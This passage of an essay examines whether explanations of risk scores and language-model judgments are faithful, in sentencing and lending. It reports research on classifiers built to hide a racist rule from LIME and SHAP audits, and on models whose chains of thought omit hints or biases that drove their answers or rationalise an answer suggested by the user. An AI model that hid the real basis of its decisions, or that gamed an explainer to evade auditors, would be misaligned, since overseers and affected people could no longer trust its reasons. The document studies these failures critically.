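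Researchers haven't agreed on which version to use. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls the marginal version standard, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard. A defendant who receives "SHAP values" therefore needs to know which kind they are.

### Six methods and one defendant

Data scientists often compute several attributions for the same prediction and find that they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found conflicting results. They were concerned when the methods differed on which inputs mattered most, in what order, or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Differences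 in the numbers alone didn't bother them, since the methods use different scales.

To measure this, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each input changes. One table had seven facts about each of 4,937 people from ProPublica's COMPAS data, and the models predicted whether COMPAS had rated each person high or low risk. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. More computing power wouldn't have fixed this, because with only seven inputs the researchers could calculate the Shapley values exactly.

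The methods disagreed more on text. In a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. But on images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when both scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient measures how the prediction would respond to a very small change in an input, whereas a Shapley value compares the defendant with a reference group, so both can be right. But someone still has to choose which one to show the defendant. Krishna and colleagues gave 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the neural network's COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in 67 percent of the disagreements in which it appeared. They mostly justified their choices by citing a method's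 theory or publication date (33 percent), its fit with their intuition (32 percent) or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent).

Choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition is a particularly bad habit here because, if a model relies on race, the accurate explanation looks wrong. One participant did notice that a method had assigned importance only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data.

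Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of settling disagreements between explanations. Only 14 people responded. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two would measure faithfulness, meaning how well each explanation fitted the model. The group is too small for a precise estimate, but it is still notable that so few would test faithfulness.

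*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are right, since two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Suppose the 22-year-old man learns that his age added 0.15 and wants to know whether his score would be lower at 23. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the inputs' shares add up to the difference between this person's output and the reference group's average output. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the share it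 would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also makes two assumptions about the model and the data:

- The input can vary continuously around the person's value, and the reference group includes some values outside the small range in question. The proof also works for inputs with enough distinct values, but not for a yes-or-no question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways in question near this person and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

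Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to guess whether the model behaves in way A or way B near this person, for example whether the risk rises or falls with age. Call the worst-case chance of a correct guess $\text{Spec}$ for models of type A and $\text{Sens}$ for models of type B. Whatever rule the person uses for guessing, the theorem states that

$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

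A score for each input may not show how a model's output would change if an input changed. Suppose a model predicts risk from age alone and gives a 22-year-old man a risk of 0.50, when the average is 0.40. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, so age must get a score of 0.10. But the predicted risk could fall steadily from age 22, or it could rise until 25 and then fall. Both curves can have an average of 0.40, so both produce the same explanation, and the man can't tell from it whether being a year older would lower his risk. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs also exist for models with many inputs.

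This is a worst-case result, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested eight standard datasets, five tables and three image collections, with ten neural networks for each. They took 20 cases, varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the model's output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at detecting whether the input mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better on images.

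The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which attributions answer these questions correctly. The man's 0.15 is still a correct description of how he differs from the reference group. The mistake is to treat it as a forecast of what would happen if he changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result. The theorem shows that this inference needs further assumptions. Running the model with the man's age set to 23 would show how it would score him at that age.

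*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different theorem, about rankings of correlated inputs, with a software-checked proof. Under predictive multiplicity, one of two equally good models may rely mainly on age at first arrest and the other on the number of arrests. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change when the developers replace one with the other. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. A defendant needs the faithful ranking, even though the next retraining may change it.

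*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) criticises these scores on logical grounds. It counts an input as relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction, and proves that, for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, Shapley values give irrelevant inputs more credit than relevant ones. The rule list from Broward County shows a milder form of the problem. Being 22 with three priors guarantees a prediction of arrest for either sex, so the man's sex is irrelevant. Yet SHAP would give his sex some credit if the reference group included all ages, because the list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, so learning that he is male raises the average prediction before his age is known. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, consider this lack of rigour especially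 serious in high-stakes uses and review methods that assign importance through formal reasoning.

### A racist classifier with harmless explanations

All these problems can arise when everyone is honest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when a model's owner wants to hide something. Using COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, they built classifiers that rated real defendants high risk if they were African-American and low risk otherwise, but whose explanations looked harmless.

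For every defendant in the test set, LIME ranked a made-up input unrelated to race as the most important. SHAP was harder to fool, but it failed to rank race first for 84 percent of defendants in the main version of the experiment and for 67 percent in a variant with two made-up inputs. The classifier built to fool LIME followed the racist rule for every defendant in the test set, and the one built to fool SHAP followed it for 91 percent.

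Nobody has shown that a real vendor has manipulated attributions in this way. But because it is possible, a court shouldn't accept an attribution as proof that a company's model ignores race, particularly if the company controls the model and has an interest in the result. An auditor could have caught these classifiers without any explanation method, by comparing their outputs for black and white defendants in the real records. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such manipulation. Even a successful defence would only cover known attacks, so a court would still need the auditor's comparison.

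### Where attributions are useful

The best case for attributions comes from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right 94 percent of the time on messages it hadn't seen. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection. An engineer can use a hint like this even if the method is often wrong, because she can check the data herself and then repair the model, whereas a defendant usually has no way to check the explanation.

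Attributions are also more dependable when the model's structure is known. In a linear score with unrelated inputs, an input's Shapley share is its weight times its distance from the average. In ProPublica's small model, each prior adds 0.269 to the score before it is converted to a probability. If the average defendant had three priors, the share for a man with five would be $0.269\times(5-3)=0.538$. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values exactly. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* computes provable bounds on the exact values, so a recipient can know how far off an estimate might be.

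Language models can give different outputs for identical inputs. If a model rates a man's risk at 0.75 in one run and 0.71 in the next, one set of shares can't add up to both. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that only some ways of computing Shapley values for language models keep the guarantees, and that the methods trade off speed and accuracy.

Better calculation doesn't settle which reference group to use. Merrick and Taly recommend first stating the question, such as why this applicant was rejected when others were accepted, and then choosing the reference group to fit it. Even *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which argues that these methods generally fail at their purpose, makes an exception for narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. A court system could create such a setting by requiring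 every explanation to use the same version of SHAP and the same reference group, such as everyone assessed in the county during the previous year. It should also publish the margin of error. With 100 random comparisons, Merrick and Taly's estimate for the hour of the day was −10 rentals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −36 to 15, so they couldn't tell whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction.

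### An exact share is still not a justification

Suppose the court uses all defendants as the reference group, calculates the shares exactly and tells the man that his age added 0.15 and his priors 0.20. The explanation is faithful, as long as he also learns what the comparison was. It helps him a little, because he can check his date of birth and his record, and his lawyer now knows that the model counted his youth against him.

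A score for each input justifies the decision no better than the readable rule list did. The 0.15 measures the effect of the defendant's age, but it isn't a reason to jail him for longer, and calculating it more precisely wouldn't make it one. He also can't work out from the two shares what would have brought his risk below the court's threshold for release.

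## Is it enough to say what would have changed the decision?

Suppose the court releases only people whose estimated risk is below 0.60, so the 22-year-old man, at 0.75, stays in jail. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, if he had had one prior offence instead of three, his estimated risk would have been 0.58 and the court would have released him.

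Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed an automated decision about them. In one of their examples, a loan applicant learns that the lender rejected her because she earns £30,000 a year and would have accepted her at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and they thought none of this required looking inside the model. A counterfactual describes only how the output depends on facts about the person, so the company can also keep its formula secret.

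The statement is also easy to check. Anyone with access to the model can enter one prior instead of three and see whether the output is 0.58.

### Finding the nearest case with a different outcome

Training holds the past cases fixed and adjusts the parameters $\theta$. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold $\theta$ fixed and adjust the facts of the case by solving

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\big(f_\theta(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

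Here $x$ is the defendant's actual facts, $x'$ is an imagined version of them, and $y'$ is the output he would have needed. The first term penalises an imagined defendant whose risk isn't close to $y'$. The second measures how far the imagined defendant is from the real one. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and in practice the software raises it in steps until the output is close enough to $y'$.

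The result depends heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for fact $k$ and the median value. Dividing by it makes years of age comparable with numbers of convictions. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squares, favours solutions that change only a few facts, which are easier to explain.

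They tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a cruder distance, which treated one grade point like one exam point, some counterfactuals required an impossible earlier grade average, such as −1.6 or 8.4. With the distance above, the counterfactuals did not change earlier grades. The network would have predicted an average first-year grade for one black student if he had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28 and had been white. This shows that its prediction for him depended on race.

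For images, the same search usually finds changes too small for a person to see, so Wachter and colleagues don't yet consider it a reliable way to explain image models.

### Two true statements about one defendant

Suppose the man's risk would also have been 0.57 if he had been 30 with the same three priors. Suppose too that these are the smallest changes to either fact that would have led to his release. Which one the software reports depends on the records it uses to measure distance:

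| Records | Typical deviation in age | Typical deviation in priors | Distance to "aged 30" | Distance to "one prior" | He hears about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 10 years | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | His age |
| County B | 5 years | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | His priors |

Both statements are true in both counties, so the choice between them determines what he learns. If he hears about his priors, he will probably think that he is in jail because of what he did. If he hears about his age, his lawyer can argue that the court is punishing him for being young. As with the choice of reference group, a court could hide the role of his age without saying anything false, here by always reporting the priors. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the decision, one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that it was irrelevant.

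They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one may mention only facts that the person can't change. This would help the man, who would hear about both his age and his priors. COMPAS has 137 inputs, so someone would still have to choose which counterfactuals to report. A court could reduce its discretion by always reporting, for each fact, the smallest change that would alone have changed the decision, even for facts such as age that nobody can change.

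He can't act on either statement, since he can't undo two offences or turn 30 before the hearing. But, as with the rule list, the one about prior offences tells him whether correcting a mistake in his record could get him released. The method suits this purpose because it changes one fact and keeps the others fixed, just as correcting a clerical error would leave his age and job unchanged. Wachter and colleagues give this as one reason for not modelling how facts affect each other, but it doesn't apply when the statement is meant as advice.

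### Changes that a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing things they can change. Their method looks for the cheapest action $a$ that does this:

$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

An output of $+1$ is the outcome the person wants, and $A(x)$ is the set of actions open to someone with facts $x$. An applicant can't change her age or own half a credit card, and she can gain a doctorate but not lose one. In one invented example, a rejected applicant can go from five credit cards to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

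If no permitted action would change the decision, the method proves it. The search by Wachter and colleagues can't do this, because it may return an impossible change even when a possible one exists. For models that aren't linear, *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) describes a check that constructs the sets of facts a person could reach and runs the model on them. The 22-year-old man would get a proof that he has no recourse, because his age and his priors can't go down and he can't wait eight years for a decision.

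Advice about recourse may leave out the main reason for a decision, as Ustun and colleagues acknowledge. If a lender rejected an applicant mostly because of a bankruptcy, it might tell her only to close two credit cards. That could be excellent advice, but she still wouldn't know why the lender rejected her.

Changing one fact often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) therefore moves from counterfactual explanations to interventions, which are actions whose effects spread to other facts. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice her savings and accepts totals of at least £60,000. She earns £40,000 and has saved £5,000, so her total is £50,000. She must earn £10,000 more if her savings stay fixed, but only about £6,700 more if she would save a quarter of any extra income.

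The correction can also go the other way. She might take a better-paid job, lose credit for her years with her old employer and get rejected again after doing what the lender advised. To give good advice, the lender has to know how such facts affect each other, and Wachter and colleagues avoided causal models partly because accurate ones are hard to build.

### How often no change would help

Some people have no recourse even in lending. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025), Lawless, Weng and colleagues fitted standard linear models to two credit datasets. Given plausible limits on what people can change, 22.2 percent of the people in one dataset and 7.4 percent in the other couldn't get the favourable prediction whatever they did. In the first dataset, checking only past applicants wrongly cleared 37.4 percent of the 155 subgroups, even though these could include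 future applicants without recourse.

Lawless and colleagues also examined a published risk score for sentencing in Pennsylvania, a simple points system with 37 inputs. Even when they let every part of a person's criminal history change and kept only age and sex fixed, they found two groups, defined by age and sex alone, that could never get a low-risk rating. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe the excluded defendants as men under 21. They report that outside experts had periodically audited the score without noticing the problem, even though the score was readable.

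Cheon and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained with the records of 29,400 people in New York State. They allowed defendants to clear their criminal histories and take part in more programmes, but not to change their age or other personal characteristics. They counted a prediction as fixed if a statistical test indicated that fewer than one percent of the permitted changes would alter it. They report that 17.3 percent of defendants predicted to be rearrested had fixed predictions. But they count 5,084 such people, which is 17.3 percent of everyone in the dataset, so the share among those predicted to be rearrested may be higher. Age at release and a label for drug abuse were the main causes of fixed predictions.

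This test allows a larger change than real defendants can make, since they can't erase their past. The people it identifies would have received an unfavorable score even with a clean record, so telling them to avoid further arrests would not help them get a favorable one.

Benefit rules cause a different problem. An applicant may fail several of them at once, and advice can only work if it addresses every independent ground for refusal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a family applies for public housing in the United States despite having assets above the $100,000 limit and owning a suitable home. A language model correctly tells the family that its assets are too high. If the family reduces them and reapplies, the agency will reject the family again because of the home.

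Arunkumar V worked through every combination of facts in simplified versions of seven rule systems. In six of them, when there were at least two grounds for refusal, fixing only one almost never changed the decision. Nothing the applicant could reasonably change would have helped in 45 percent of these cases for food assistance, 70 percent for student aid and 86 percent for public housing. These are shares of possible cases, not of real applicants, who may be concentrated in the easier cases.

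A counterfactual calculated from the rules themselves would have spared the family their wasted effort, because the search doesn't stop until the decision changes. Arunkumar V also found that checking whether an explanation's stated reasons were correct hardly helped identify bad advice. It is better to apply the suggested changes and see whether the outcome is different.

### Advice that stops working when the model changes

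A loan applicant may need a year to raise her income, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. Advice to make only the smallest change that would have led to approval is especially likely to become outdated, because it takes her just past the cut-off, where a slight shift in the model can mean she is rejected again.

In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) simulated this with 39 datasets. They trained a model on part of the data, gave advice to the people it rejected and assumed they all followed it. They then trained replacement models on new data and counted how many of these people the replacements accepted. They don't give an overall failure rate, and an average would not be very informative, because the share accepted ranged from almost none to almost all depending on the data and the method.

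Researchers have developed methods for giving sturdier advice, which should survive most updates to the model. But Ganesh and colleagues found that such advice tends to push people towards the profile of the typical successful applicant, who usually belongs to the majority. In most of their datasets, sturdier advice went with larger gaps between groups in how much people had to do. The evidence for these methods is also mixed. When *RecourseBench* (2026) repeated the tests of one well-known method, 36 of 72 results came within 15 percent of the published figures. The average success rates were mostly close, but the figures for how much applicants had to change often weren't.

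Ganesh and colleagues want the lender to share the burden by choosing a new model that honours its old advice. If a proportion $p$ of the equally good replacements would accept an applicant, the chance that at least one of $k$ random candidates does is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.6$ and three candidate models, this is 94 percent. But the lender can deploy only one model for everybody, and a model that approves her after she follows its advice may reject someone else who did the same. In the simulations, choosing among 10 or 100 candidates helped most when advice already worked fairly often, and hardly at all when it almost always failed.

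*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that even robust advice can fail because of trends in the world. For example, an income of £45,000 may no longer be enough if incomes rise generally. People who follow the advice can also affect the next model, because it may be trained on their new data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proposes requiring the updated model to still accept these people.

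I think a lender could often solve the problem more simply by promising in writing to approve the loan if the applicant reaches £45,000 within a year, whatever its new model predicts. The lender would make a few loans that it now considers too risky, but the applicant could rely on what it told her.

### Loans, benefits and sentences

In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that a firm might only need to say how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something similar, although they believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The court's version seems to require more than the single nearest counterfactual, since "how far" implies describing the effects of several changes. But the person doesn't have to be able to make any of those changes. The judges wanted people to be able to contest a decision,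 and knowing how their age affected it can help them do that, even though they can't change their age to get a better decision next time, which is the aim of recourse.

Recourse is well suited to decisions about credit and many benefits. People can apply again, they control some of the relevant facts, and the lender or agency usually has no reason to object if they change those facts. Following the advice should still improve the outcome the model is meant to predict. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of a university that counts the books in an applicant's home. Buying 1,000 books would improve her chances of admission without making her a better student.

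A counterfactual explanation fits sentencing badly, because the court is judging a past act using a record that the defendant can't change. It can help him find an error or expose a factor that his lawyer can challenge, so a court that uses a risk score should provide one. But it can't justify the sentence any more than the rule list or the feature attributions could.

Parole is different, because a board may review the same prisoner several times and he can act on an explanation between reviews. Telling him which programme would lower his score could be valuable, but if the model relies mostly on past convictions, completing a programme may not change the score. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that such a model can be right about the average risk of people with a certain history and still give too little weight to evidence that one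 of them has changed. If nothing a prisoner does in ten years could move his score below the cutoff, the board should know that before it treats the score as evidence of what he is like now.

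## Can a language model state its own reasons?

The explanations described so far all come from outside the model. An expert calculates each input's share of the result, or software searches for the nearest case with a different outcome. A language model, which is trained to continue text, can write its own explanation. If a court gives it a burglar's file, it can write a page much like the one a human judge would give an appeal court, citing the statute, weighing his record against his age and arriving at four years in prison.

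But the page of reasons is also output from an opaque model, and those reasons may not have influenced the four-year sentence. Researchers can test this by changing a detail in the file and checking whether the sentence and the stated reasons change with it.

### A war-crimes appeal for GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that an earlier experiment had put to 31 American federal judges. The case comes from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions combine a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower-court decision that follows or departs from precedent. Nothing else differs, so any systematic difference in the rulings must come from those two changes.

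Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy didn't. Law students had responded the same way, while the federal judges had done the opposite. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's model Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, describes how they tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would decide, and they told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

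This experiment is also a modest test of faithfulness. If GPT-4o writes that precedent decided the appeal, the claim is believable, because changing the precedent changed the rulings. The evidence covers only this one case and these two factors.

Posner himself doubts that it holds generally. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on his April 2026 lecture, in which he described another experiment. The models made no mistakes in working out which state's or country's law applied to a dispute, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. He still listed the models' inability to explain themselves reliably as an obstacle to replacing judges, since "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

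Models also look consistent when they choose a sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Compared with the judges' sentences, the models' varied less and were closer to the judges' average. But several runs of one model are more like repeated decisions by one judge than decisions by 123 judges. Similar sentences for the same file also don't show whether the sentence would change if an irrelevant detail in the file did.

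### One irrelevant sentence in the file

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests whether adding a detail to the description of a criminal case changes a language model's judgment. The detail might be that the defendant is unemployed, is a Muslim or has savings of a million yuan. The paper compares the model's judgments with and without such details for 65 kinds of fact, using 177,100 case descriptions.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* collected 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models and varied the defendant's sexual orientation. The models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, mostly in scenarios where the context made sexual orientation salient. Reminding the models of general legal principles reduced the gap but didn't remove it. None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, so a reader could not have learned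 from them that it affected the average sentence. The experiment doesn't show whether it lengthened any particular defendant's sentence.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such omissions in decisions about loans, jobs and university places. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests facts that might affect the decisions. For each fact, software writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the fact and one that removes it, and the model under test decides both. If the fact shifts decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, the researchers check the reasoning in the pairs with opposite decisions. They report an unstated influence if the reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30 percent of those pairs.

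Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable problem in the rejection but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

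Most of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring were also between three and five points, and they often favoured women or applicants with names associated with black Americans. A third of all the effects they detected had 95 percent confidence intervals that included zero, so some of them may be noise.

These results are consistent with the war-crimes experiment, in which GPT-4o had to either uphold or reverse a decision and precedent favored one outcome. Deciding a borderline loan or the length of a prison sentence leaves more room for small influences, and detecting a three-point shift takes thousands of comparisons. Sympathy may also matter in other settings. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used 20 models as simulated jurors and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional appeals by the defendant could make the verdict harsher, and the ideology that the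 prompt assigned to a juror strongly affected severity.

### Giving the model a hint

These experiments mostly detect an influence by averaging over many cases. A planted hint makes it easier to examine single answers.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues started this line of work in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They studied the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their chains of thought contained other reasons for the choice. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

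Later models write much longer chains of thought, because developers train them to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. A court therefore shouldn't treat the length of a model's explanation as a sign that the explanation is honest.

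Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with public parameters, again including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint drove their answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 percent of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

The higher figures are less reassuring than they look, because Young counted what the models wrote while thinking. These models write a long thinking text and then a separate answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

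| Where words about the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A defendant who received only the answer would have learned nothing about the hint in two thirds of these cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in the other test, mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 92.5 percent of its cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of 819 answers. A court that uses such a model should therefore keep the thinking text and give it to the defence.

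These percentages are rough. A model can write "pattern" or "source", two of the words Young searched for, without stating that a hint determined its answer. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. When Young classified one set of cases in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. None of the questions asked for a criminal sentence, so the rates may not apply in court.

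An incomplete chain of thought can still help a monitor looking for signs of misconduct. But Young cites a warning by Korbak and colleagues (2025) that chains of thought may become less legible and less faithful when developers reward a model only for its final answers.

### Naming a law and applying it

Legal reasoning permits a more direct test, because the model usually names the rule that is supposed to decide the case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts the same and changed the rule. For example, if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent, the researchers might ask a model whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

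The study tested seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 30 cases for most comparisons. The prompt instructed the models to name the correct rule, and they did so in 66.7 to 100 percent of their outputs. When the rule changed, the verdict changed in 30.0 to 76.7 percent of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

An unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake, because the facts may violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues' clearest result comes from a task about confidentiality agreements. They selected the 12 cases in which the two questions had different correct answers, so a model that applied the rules properly would always change its verdict. The models did so in only 50.0 to 66.7 percent of these cases. Each case accounts for about eight percentage points, but even the best model failed to change its verdict in four of the 12.

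In another task, replacing the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 21.7 percent of the answers. That may be reasonable, because the surrounding text often describes what the earlier court decided, and a lawyer who had read that text wouldn't need the name either.

Rewording the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning changed 13.8 to 23.3 percent of verdicts. The paper includes this figure only for comparison, but it may be the most worrying one for a defendant. If a verdict depends on how a clerk words the question, the model's stated reasons can't fully account for it.

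### Looking inside the network

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal activity can also compare a stated reason with the calculation itself. In the best-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something a person can describe, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. To check the result, they suppressed or boosted some features in the original model and saw whether its output changed as expected.

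The model worked out the sum along two paths at once:

- **Rough size:** features for "about 36" and "about 60" activated a feature for a sum of about 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. But when the researchers asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model's training text contains many of their explanations. The model had learned adding and describing addition as separate skills, and nothing in its training had required its description to match its method.

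Another example from the same work is closer to what might happen in court. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the result of a calculation with a cosine it couldn't work out, and added that the user had got 4. The model's written working proceeded step by step to 4, but internally it had started from 4 and worked backwards to a value for the cosine that would give that answer. A model given a prosecutor's recommendation of ten years could similarly start from the ten years and pick aggravating factors to fit.

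Nobody can yet use this method to check a sentencing opinion. Lindsey and colleagues found it informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of what the model did. Their prompts were also short, whereas a presentence report runs to many pages.

A cheaper technique, the logit lens, reads a model's internal state as words. At each word, a language model holds a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and its last layer turns the final version of this list into a probability for every possible next word. The logit lens applies that last step early or at places where the model isn't about to give its verdict:

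$$P_t=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\cdot\text{LN}(h_t)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after sentence $t$, $\text{LN}$ rescales it, $W_U$ gives each word a score and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sadhu and colleagues used this to track the probabilities of "yes" and "no" through a model's reasoning. They treated the verdict as settled from the first sentence after which one answer stayed at least 1.5 times as probable as the other until the end.

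If a model settled on a verdict before mentioning any law, its legal reasons would look like an afterthought. Sadhu and colleagues never observed this in the human-rights cases, but their test could hardly have detected it, because the models usually named the law in their opening sentence and the researchers took their first reading at the end of that sentence. Young cites a different study that probed models' internal activity and found that they often settle on an answer early and then go on writing reasons.

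Sadhu and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues, who compared internal readings with the answers expressed in the text for nine models on seven benchmarks. The two agreed on 61.9 percent of reasoning steps. Some of the disagreements are probably cases where the reading was right and the text was misleading, so the other 38.1 percent can't be treated as the method's error rate. The true error rate is hard to establish because there is no independent record of what a model had settled on. Even a perfect reading of "yes" or "no" would show when a verdict formed but not which facts led to it.

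### Reasons that justify without having caused the decision

The schoolbook method proves that 36 and 59 make 95, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't get the answer that way. Perhaps a court should want only that kind of proof, since an appeal court reviews the reasons in a judgment without examining what happened in the judge's brain.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh defends this position in detail. He imagines a program that writes persuasive arguments for each possible result and chooses the result with the most persuasive one. A panel of perhaps ten experts would compare its opinions with those of average human judges without knowing which were which. If the program did at least as well, Volokh would let it decide cases. He accepts that its opinions might not describe why it reached a result, and adds that human judges often can't tell why they reached theirs.

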